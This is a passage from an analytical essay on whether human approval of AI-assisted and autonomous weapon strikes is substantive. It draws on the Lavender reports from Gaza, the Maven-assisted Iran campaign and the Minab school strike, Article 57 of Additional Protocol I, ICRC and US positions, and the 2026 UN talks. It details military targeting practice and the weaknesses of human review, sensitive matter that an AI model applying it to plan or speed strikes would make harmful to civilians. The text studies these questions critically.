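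One of the cases Lieblich cites is more permissive than this suggests. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971, Britain's highest court let a ministry refuse grants for cheap items under a fixed policy, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials may decide by rule if they remain open to exceptions. The family in the apartment block cannot write to the brigade, so somebody would have to look on their behalf for new facts that might justify an exception.

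Heller argues that the people who determine an autonomous weapon's types of target decide to kill, and that the machine decides nothing. Those people may have thought hard, but only about a type of target, and Heyns wanted someone to think about each use of force. A more troubling reply to Heyns is that war has seldom worked that way. Gun crews shell positions without knowing who is there, and one purpose of a military order is to spare soldiers from weighing the reasons for themselves. If armies owe every target individual consideration, much lawful warfare already falls short. Lieblich accepts a similar conclusion for landmines, suggesting that they may be indiscriminate because they bind discretion in advance.

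Shany and Shereshevsky defend a more modest claim that withstands this reply better. The law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always hold fire. They cite, among others, George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that fires at every lawful target removes that choice. They accept that programming restraint into weapons would weaken the argument, and that a large reduction in suffering from using such weapons might outweigh it.

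They also think that an officer who follows an AI system's recommendations keeps the freedom that matters, because the officer can still formally refuse. The Orwell story suggests otherwise. Orwell saw the soldier holding up his trousers and didn't shoot. An officer who sees a symbol on a map has the same formal freedom but may never see a reason to use it.

This argument is strongest when people are in or near the target, and it underlies some calls to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Nobody owes consideration to an incoming missile, but an attack on an object can also kill people, as in Carpenter's example of a strike on a generator that keeps dialysis patients alive.

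### What the officer can still decide

In the town, earlier decisions have settled some questions for good reason. Others are formally undecided, but the officer has no means of answering them.

| Question | Who dealt with it earlier | What the officer can do now | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are rocket launchers lawful targets? | Lawyers and senior staff | Nothing | It can stay closed |
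| Is this truck a launcher? | Engineers, through the profile | Trust the match | Video of the truck, and the signs behind the match |
| Who is in the block tonight? | An analyst, using last week's data | Read the estimate | The date of the data, and a fresh look |
| Are two deaths excessive for this launcher? | A general, who set only an upper limit | Reject the strike, without knowing what the launcher is worth | Intelligence on the launcher, and authority to insist on less harm |
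| Is there a better option? | Developers, who chose how the software ranks options | Choose among those on the screen | The options the software dropped, including waiting |
| Should the army hold fire anyway? | Nobody | Refuse | Authority to refuse without first proving the software wrong |

So the officer still has something to decide. Even a strike within the limit of three deaths could be excessive if, say, the launcher is already wrecked. The officer may also refuse. But an officer who sees only a number and a marker could have little reason for refusing beyond unease, which is hard to defend to a superior.

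An officer can exercise real judgment in approving a strike without reconsidering whether armies may attack rocket launchers, just as a judge decides a case under a statute she cannot rewrite. The claim that thorough judgment in advance leaves nothing to decide is therefore too strong. Approval becomes empty when the officer is never asked to decide the questions that differ from one strike to the next.

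The officer's approval is a formality if nothing the officer could learn in the time available would change the answer. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supports a passage in the UN draft that would treat weapons needing "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. On that reading, the software, the bomb and the button might together count as an autonomous weapon, even though a person approves every strike. Article 36 also argues that control matters most when people use a weapon, and that designers have to make such control possible. Here, the designers of the officer's screen decided long ago whether it would show the video or only the marker.

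Reopening these questions takes time. The officer might need fifteen minutes to watch the video, find out how old the estimate is and consider waiting until the truck moves away from the building, but the launcher's crew could drive off in ten. An army that wants substantive approvals has to accept that some launchers will get away and fire again.

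## Is approving each target more substantive in practice?

Critics of advance judgment often assume that the real judgment happens when someone approves a particular target. The campaigns in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026 offer some evidence on this. In each, AI systems helped propose large numbers of targets, and both militaries say that people made the decisions.

### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists,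 without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples from the investigation: a person with the same name as a Hamas member, and a person who had inherited a phone number. An officer who checks only that the target is male would catch such errors only if the person were a woman.

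The Israeli military replied, in the Inquirer's paraphrase, that the computer's data were only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. That doesn't establish whether human approval was substantive, because an officer can treat a recommendation as advice and still accept it in 20 seconds.

The investigation relies on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation, and a parallel report in the Guardian used the same ones, so the Guardian report is not independent confirmation. The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own practice, although the Lieber Institute article applies it to operators in general. The reported policy is probably more informative than the exact number of seconds, because many officers will not look at the evidence if nobody requires them to, however long they have.

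Israel had previously allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives, according to Fortune (2024). If the reporting is right, somebody senior to the reviewing officers widened the class of targets, relaxed the checks and set permissive limits on civilian deaths. Those decisions, made in advance, left the officers little to do except check for obvious mistakes.

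### How long a check takes

A former Israeli chief of staff said one of the military's AI systems could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously, Tech Brew reports. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 100 targets in about 33 minutes.

Suppose instead that a proper check takes 30 minutes. The officer finds a recent image, looks at the age of the intelligence and asks an analyst about anything odd. The same 100 targets take 50 working hours. Under the old system, one officer could have checked a whole year's targets this way in 25 hours, or about three working days.

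| Targets per day | Time on each | Total working time | Reviewers needed, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

Thirty minutes per target is only an assumption, and an isolated radar might need much less. At thirty minutes each, one reviewer can check 16 targets in an eight-hour day. However long each check takes, a commander has to find enough reviewers or strike fewer targets. The reviewer usually controls neither staffing nor tempo. Commanders set the tempo when they plan a campaign, and training more reviewers can take years. Reviewers can therefore make a substantive decision on each target only if others have arranged enough staff and a manageable tempo well in advance.

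The extra hours also seem more worthwhile given the errors they might prevent. If 10% of 100 targets are wrong, the list contains about ten people whom the army has no reason to attack. Fifty hours of checking would come to five hours for each of them if the reviewers found them all. They would probably miss some, but even ten or twenty hours seems a short time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong person's home.

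### A thousand targets in a day

When the United States opened its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, it relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose, which quotes the declaration, adds that military leaders have repeatedly promised that people will remain the final decision-makers.

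Spending half an hour on each of 2,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. Finishing in four days would require ten or eleven people on duty around the clock, or about 32 people in total if each worked an eight-hour shift every day. This is not many for a force that can hit 2,000 targets in that time, though they would need the right training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

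The reviewers could also have checked many of the fixed targets in the weeks before the four days began, because the United States chose when to start and buildings, unlike rocket launchers on trucks, don't move. They could then have briefly rechecked those targets for changes.

More reviewers would not be enough if commanders acted on everything the software could propose. Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. If each took half an hour to review, one hour of output would occupy 63 reviewers for a full working day. Before anyone approves an individual target, someone has to decide how many recommendations go forward.

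### The school in Minab

On the campaign's first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm, although it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

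The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. A wall apparently separated it from the compound by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

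A reviewer could therefore have studied the database entry for half an hour and still approved the strike, but one with a current photograph might have spotted the playground in 20 seconds. Sources made a similar point in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* in March, saying that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

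AI's role in the strike is less clear. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named several causes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

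CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Perhaps these alerts were in other software, or were too general to single out the school. The public evidence does not show whether either explanation is right, or whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

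The Pentagon has done little to answer these questions publicly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. The findings were still unpublished in October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site. Petraeus may well be right, but everything that went wrong could still have happened with a human making the final decision, and nobody has shown that this person had the information to decide otherwise.

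Staffing cuts are the clearest example of an earlier decision that affected the approvals. Erfan reports that the Pentagon, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, and that the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If that one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, working nonstop, they would have had about 86 seconds for each.

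On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the U.S. House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses, who included staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab strike is consistent with that warning, but stale data and missing staff could have led to the same strike without AI.

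The United States also made grave mistakes before this campaign. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof describes Minab as another preventable tragedy "with an AI twist". The earlier strikes are a reason not to assume that approvals were sound before AI sped them up.

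### How readily people defer

Experiments can test one part of the problem, whether people stick to their own judgment when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with about 560 people in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or allies. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said whether it was an enemy or an ally, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds.

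When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% after the random advice.

The participants were not trained soldiers. They saw the images so briefly that they had good reason to doubt themselves, and they could not look again. An officer with half an hour and access to fresh imagery is in a much better position, so the result probably applies more to 20-second approvals than to careful ones. It still suggests that a hurried second reviewer may do little more than repeat the first opinion.

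Familiarity with AI also seems to affect how much people defer to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among officers. If it holds for them, a short introductory course on a targeting system could make its users defer to it more than no course would.

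In 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in US military tests, while human analysts managed about 84%, Tech Brew reports. Deferring to a machine is sensible if it is more accurate than the person, but an analyst who had simply adopted Maven's answers then would have made more mistakes than one who ignored it. The figures concern tasks such as telling a truck from a tree, and the software has changed since.

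### What each side may infer

Defenders of advance judgment can fairly use this evidence against a rule that only requires a person to approve each strike. The United States warned in 2018 that an operator might press a button reflexively, and the reports from Gaza describe something close to that. Defenders can also point out that a rule made in advance, such as a Pentagon ban on striking any building not imaged in the past month, might have protected the school in Minab.

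Hollow approvals do not show that advance judgment is adequate, because the people who worked in advance failed as well. Officials left the databases unconnected for years, made vetting optional and cut the civilian-protection staff. In Gaza, the reported policy, also set in advance, did not require officers to check. If hollow approvals count against individual decisions, these choices count at least as much against advance judgment.

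Critics can infer that when commanders set a fast tempo, reviewers may be unable to make a substantive decision. The Lieber Institute article similarly argues that the flexible American standard may work well in short, narrow engagements but can become oversight in name only in a long campaign with many targets. But critics cannot conclude that requiring a person to approve every strike would have saved the people in Minab, since a person probably did approve that strike.

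Neither side has much evidence about whether AI made targeting worse overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, with no evidence that AI reduced it. That counts against claims that AI has made strikes safer, but harm might have risen for other reasons, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes.

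Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could help, and Ramos thinks such software might have changed the outcome of the firefight in Afghanistan. But some staff already expected Maven to catch stale data, and a real checking function may encourage them to check even less themselves. Officials also reportedly ignored earlier alerts, so a commander would need a rule that a flag stops the strike until a named person has resolved it.

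A military could test whether its approvals are substantive by recording how often reviewers reject a target and by slipping in targets it knows are wrong. If a tenth of the list is mistaken and reviewers reject one target in a thousand, they are missing nearly all the errors. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published such figures.

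## What does the law of war require a human to judge, and when?

Treaties on the law of war require people to check the target, weigh the expected harm and stop if the facts turn out to be different, but none explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. How close to a strike people must make these judgments depends largely on what counts as one "attack", a word the treaties define only loosely.

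### Article 57

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It assigns the main tasks, such as verifying the target and weighing the expected harm, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Attackers must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

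The words "plan or" in Article 57 support the case for advance judgment. The states that negotiated the article evidently expected people to make some of these judgments before firing. An officer who picks a smaller bomb on Monday for a raid on Thursday is doing what the article requires.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack when the facts turn out to be different is harder to satisfy in advance. Article 57 does not specify who must act on it. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A gun crew usually includes such a person. If an autonomous weapon has flown out of radio contact, there may be no such person, and a force that isn't monitoring the attack is unlikely to learn of new facts.

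The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2025) that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues after they are issued. The ICRC says people must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It also says a commander cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse for not stopping it if another available weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians.

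"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A captain with missiles ten seconds away has no time for a slower alternative, so using the automatic gun is still lawful. It is harder to justify having nobody watching when a commander has all day to look for trucks.

Approving every target is not enough to satisfy Article 57 either. Somebody probably approved the strike on the school in Minab. If that person could have obtained a current satellite photograph and did not, they failed to verify the target adequately, even though they made the decision late enough.

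The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. The ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which would bind both states even so.

### One attack or many?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. This rarely matters for a rifle, but it matters a great deal for a drone that searches a district for twelve hours and destroys any rocket launcher it recognizes.

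Suppose the commander expects the drone to find ten launchers, probably nine in open fields and one behind an apartment block, where the strike would kill twelve civilians. If the whole activation is one attack, the commander weighs twelve deaths against ten launchers and may find that acceptable. If each strike is an attack, nine are easy to justify, but the tenth would kill twelve civilians to destroy a single launcher, and the commander may have to rule it out.

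How Article 57 applies also depends on when an attack begins. If it begins only when the drone's sensor finds a launcher, nobody "decides upon" it, because the commander made the last human choice hours earlier. In that case, either the article's duties bind no one, or nobody can lawfully use such a weapon.

The ICRC avoids this by treating each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation. This is a little circular, since it dates the start of the attack by when a human is involved. But starting the attack this early has a precedent in the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several rules about attacks when soldiers lay a mine, long before anyone steps on it.

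The precedent also shows the risk of judging so early, because minefields can outlast the military need for them by years. The 1996 protocol therefore requires fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines keep working. In 1997, a large majority of states decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person approaches or touches them, and banned them.

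Support for a broader unit comes mainly from statements about proportionality. According to the ICRC, Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom have said that military advantage must be assessed from the attack as a whole, and not only from isolated parts of it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes a similar position. These statements concern only the advantage side of the comparison, and none defines an attack as everything a weapon does between being switched on and off. But a lawyer defending the twelve-hour search as a single attack would probably begin with them.

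That lawyer would face several difficulties. A study group of the International Law Association, whose work the ICRC cites, concluded that even an attack "as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits. The ICRC would let commanders consider strikes together only if the strikes are related, for example when several drones attack the radars of one air-defense system. Ten launchers that happen to appear in the same district on the same night are not obviously related in that way. Article 51 of the Protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target, so the broad reading is weakest in densely populated areas.

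A force that relies on the broad reading also takes on a longer duty to suspend the attack when facts change. If the attack lasts twelve hours, so does the duty. A commander cannot treat the whole night as one attack when counting the launchers and then treat the attack as over once the drone is airborne.

The proportionality rule seems better read as applying to each strike separately, unless the strikes serve a single objective. If unrelated strikes were judged together, a commander could make almost any one of them look acceptable by leaving the weapon on longer and adding more targets to the total.

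The same problem can arise when a person approves targets that an AI system proposes. An officer who approves a list of thirty buildings with a single signature, rather than considering each strike separately, is judging the typical building on the list and may not notice that one has a family in the basement.

### What a planner can settle beforehand

A planner can deal with some parts of each legal duty in advance, but other parts depend on the facts at the time of the strike.

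| Duty | What people can settle in advance | What depends on the facts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objects | Whether this type of object is inherently military | Whether destroying this one still offers an advantage |
| Estimate civilian harm | The weapon's effects, the usual traffic, the worst foreseeable case | Who is near the target |
| Estimate military advantage | What such targets are worth to the plan | What this one is worth after earlier strikes |
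| Choose the weapon and method | Nearly everything | Whether a safer option has become available |
| Warn civilians | The warning itself | Whether people were able to leave |
| Cancel or suspend | The means of noticing a change and of stopping | The decision to stop |

**Distinction.** An object is a legitimate target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar practically always meets the first condition, so people can classify it years ahead. But even a tank may stop meeting the second condition, for example if a cease-fire begins.

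Most other objects are civilian until somebody uses them for war. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle temporarily requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a legitimate target only during that use. A weapon that searches for such vehicles could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. People's status can change even faster, within seconds if a soldier is wounded or surrenders. The International Law Association's study group warned that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

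Advance judgment can satisfy the requirement of distinction to the extent that a target's classification will still hold at the time of the strike. The law sets no time limit, and probably could not, because a submarine remains a military target for decades while a requisitioned truck may be returned to its owner within hours.

The proportionality rule leaves more room for advance judgment than critics sometimes acknowledge. It concerns the harm an attacker expects, so any human judgment about proportionality is a forecast, even one a pilot makes just before firing. A planner who forecasts carefully from good information can therefore comply with the rule even if a bus then appears without warning.

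But the forecast must be about the specific attack. The ICRC points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or where, and so cannot estimate the harm from any particular strike. It concludes that the user must ensure every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

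One way to judge proportionality in advance is to consider the worst foreseeable strike. If that strike would be proportionate, nobody needs to weigh the others one by one. In a stretch of open sea that a navy has cleared of civilian shipping, the worst strike on a warship might harm no civilians. In a town, the worst strike might be on a launcher parked against a crowded shelter, and no planner could approve that in advance. The planner would have to keep the weapon out of the town or require a person to decide before it strikes anything near a building.

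The military advantage in the comparison can also change. Destroying the first radar may open a corridor for a force's bombers, after which destroying the fifth gives very little further advantage. The same number of expected civilian deaths could therefore be acceptable for the first strike but excessive for the fifth, even if the sites are identical.

People take some precautions almost entirely in advance, such as choosing which warhead to fit. Cancelling an attack is harder to arrange in advance. Engineers can build a weapon that switches itself off after an hour or when it leaves an area, and this may prevent many bad strikes, but in the ICRC's view such a feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The law may also require a commander choosing between two autonomous weapons to use the one that a person can stop quickly.

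### How the ICRC and the United States differ

The ICRC does not quite ask for a human decision on every strike, and the United States does not quite say that no strike needs one.

The ICRC and the United States both hold that the duties fall on people. The ICRC writes that a human always decides to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, even if some people describe the machine as deciding. The United States argued in 2018 that a weapon need not make legal assessments if the people using it do. Both accept that a commander can make the required judgments when activating the weapon, at least in some circumstances. The ICRC accepts this because of its view of when an attack begins.

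The disagreement is about how specific those judgments must be. The ICRC holds that the rules presuppose "context-specific" human judgment, meaning judgment about a particular operation, its location and the civilians nearby. It thinks commanders can exercise such judgment over an autonomous weapon only under strict limits on what the weapon may strike, where and for how long. The United States opposes any fixed standard of control and would decide how much human involvement is appropriate for each weapon.

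Mistakes that people can predict only as a rate illustrate the difference. Suppose 240 civilian trucks will cross the district during the drone's twelve hours, and testers have found that it mistakes one truck in 200 for a launcher. The commander should expect it to attack about one civilian truck, without knowing which. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it amounts to an indiscriminate attack, so the commander would be barred from using the drone there. The American directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels. An official applying it might accept the loss of one truck if the launchers are killing enough people, or might refuse, since the directive does not define an acceptable level.

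Defenders of the American approach can reply that every weapon has an error rate, and that the law has never banned shells or guided bombs for going astray. This is fair, and the ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes" does sound stricter than the standard for ordinary weapons, though the reference to reasonably foreseeable changes softens it somewhat. But a stray shell usually lands near a target someone chose, in an area someone has considered, whereas the drone could mistakenly strike a truck no one has seen, anywhere in the district. Shortening the search and emptying the area would make the two cases more alike.

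Article 57 does not settle the matter. It mentions those who plan or decide on attacks, but it does not use the word "context" or set a rule for how recent a judgment must be. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and that this law does not answer every question about autonomous weapons. That is one reason it wants a new treaty, and also a reason for caution about claims that the law already requires what the ICRC recommends. Under the American position, commanders must judge, but they get little help in deciding whether last week's information is good enough.

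### What states agreed in 2019

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to such weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability cannot pass to machines. Another allows human-machine interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life.

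In its report that year, the expert group that conducts the talks added that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully, a sentence the ICRC quotes in support of its position. The group did not specify whose judgment is essential, or how long before a strike that person may exercise it. Together with the principle on stages, the sentence broadly permits judgment in advance, so the United States and its critics could both accept the 2019 texts without giving anything up.

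### The elements of September 2026

The expert group adopted a more detailed report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement whose legal form is undecided.

The elements begin with a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted text, which covers weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The text excludes weapons restricted to a specific target or group of targets that personnel have chosen. A United Nations transcript of the final day records the chair's explanation that the definition depends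 on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for.

Sari thinks the wording may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. That combination might exist only for that strike, so the lawyers and testers who review weapons would have trouble examining it before use.

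The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the elements a week later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He said they also require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. They include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

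The word order in "control and human judgment" was a compromise. A July draft had "human judgement and control", according to an ICRC (2026) working paper. "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the older phrase but only judgment in the newer one, so a reader might conclude that a machine could supply the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the original but could support the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

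The requirement goes somewhat further than the 2019 principles, since it covers control as well as judgment and, to some extent, how people exercise them. But it ties both to compliance with existing law, so a state that thinks the law already permits a commander to judge once, at activation, can read the new requirement the same way.

Türkiye put such a reading on the record shortly before the group adopted the report. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon from start to finish, according to the United Nations transcript. She also said that one subparagraph does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has previously authorized.

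The first of these readings is less radical than it sounds. Requiring constant direct control would rule out practically every autonomous weapon, and even the ICRC does not ask for that. The point about parameters is more important because, although navigation is fairly harmless, self-protection could include shooting at whatever the weapon identifies as a threat. If prior authorization is enough for that, a state could argue that it is enough for other uses of force too. However, Türkiye spoke only for itself, and the chair suspended the meeting soon afterwards, so the lack of objections does not show that other states agreed.

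The elements are not binding. The day before their adoption, France reminded the group that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that states were not developing new international law, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. The chair had just deleted a paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" belonged in a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Türkiye said that "must" in the text refers only to obligations that each state already has.

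Several supporters of stricter rules were disappointed. Austria said at the September preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The elements omit a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to take up again in December. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text failed to reflect all the progress states had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

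The elements may still have some influence. A government that joined the consensus will find it awkward to claim that human judgment is unnecessary, and military lawyers may cite the text when they review weapons. But the text is much more useful against a state that wants no human judgment than against one that says it exercised that judgment in advance.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

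The expert group recommended that the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Under consensus, any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

Some states hoped to start negotiating a treaty at once. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

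Russia had already said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers led to a weaker agreement. The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text, as Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports.

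Instead, the expert group will go on drafting rules until 2028. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), the conference left the group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. States that want a treaty therefore have another chance, but the group also works by consensus, and the United States and Russia are both members. In the meantime, a commander who wants to leave a drone searching for twelve hours still has to find the answer in Article 57, or in the customary version of its rules.

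## Do fire-and-forget weapons show that judgment at launch is enough?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that guide themselves after launch, and few governments object to them. Defenders of advance judgment treat this as a precedent, arguing that if a soldier may fire a homing missile and turn away, a commander may also launch a weapon that searches for its own targets. How far the precedent applies depends on what the person had already decided at launch.

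### What these weapons do after launch

The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, leaves very little to be decided after launch. The gunner finds a tank in the sight and locks the missile's infrared seeker onto it before firing. In flight, the seeker follows the image of that tank and does not search for others.

An anti-ship missile often flies farther than the crew launching it can see. The crew enters the position where it expects the enemy ship to be, and the missile flies there, switches on its radar and homes in on a ship. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts, explains that some missiles compare what their sensors detect with stored target signatures. Some destroy or deactivate themselves if they find nothing.

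The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) homes in on the radio emissions of enemy radars. A pilot can fire it at a radar that is already transmitting, or toward an area where one is likely to switch on. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, also attacks radars, but it circles over an area until it detects a signal that matches its stored signatures, then dives on the source. It can be launched before anyone has detected a radar.

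The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, releases two submunitions above the target area. They descend by parachute while scanning the ground for vehicles, and each fires at a vehicle it detects. The gunners choose the target area but not which vehicles in it are hit.

Shipboard guns such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper stay with their crews and fire automatically at incoming missiles. At least 30 states have defensive weapons of this general kind, according to the ICRC's meeting report, and some have been in use since the 1980s.

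Published figures are patchy, and those below are approximate.

| Weapon | Target profile | Search after launch or activation | What the user has chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | The infrared image of one tank | None; the flight lasts well under a minute | That tank |
| Anti-ship missile | A ship's radar reflection or stored signature | Depends on the distance and the age of the sighting | Usually one ship, at a predicted position |
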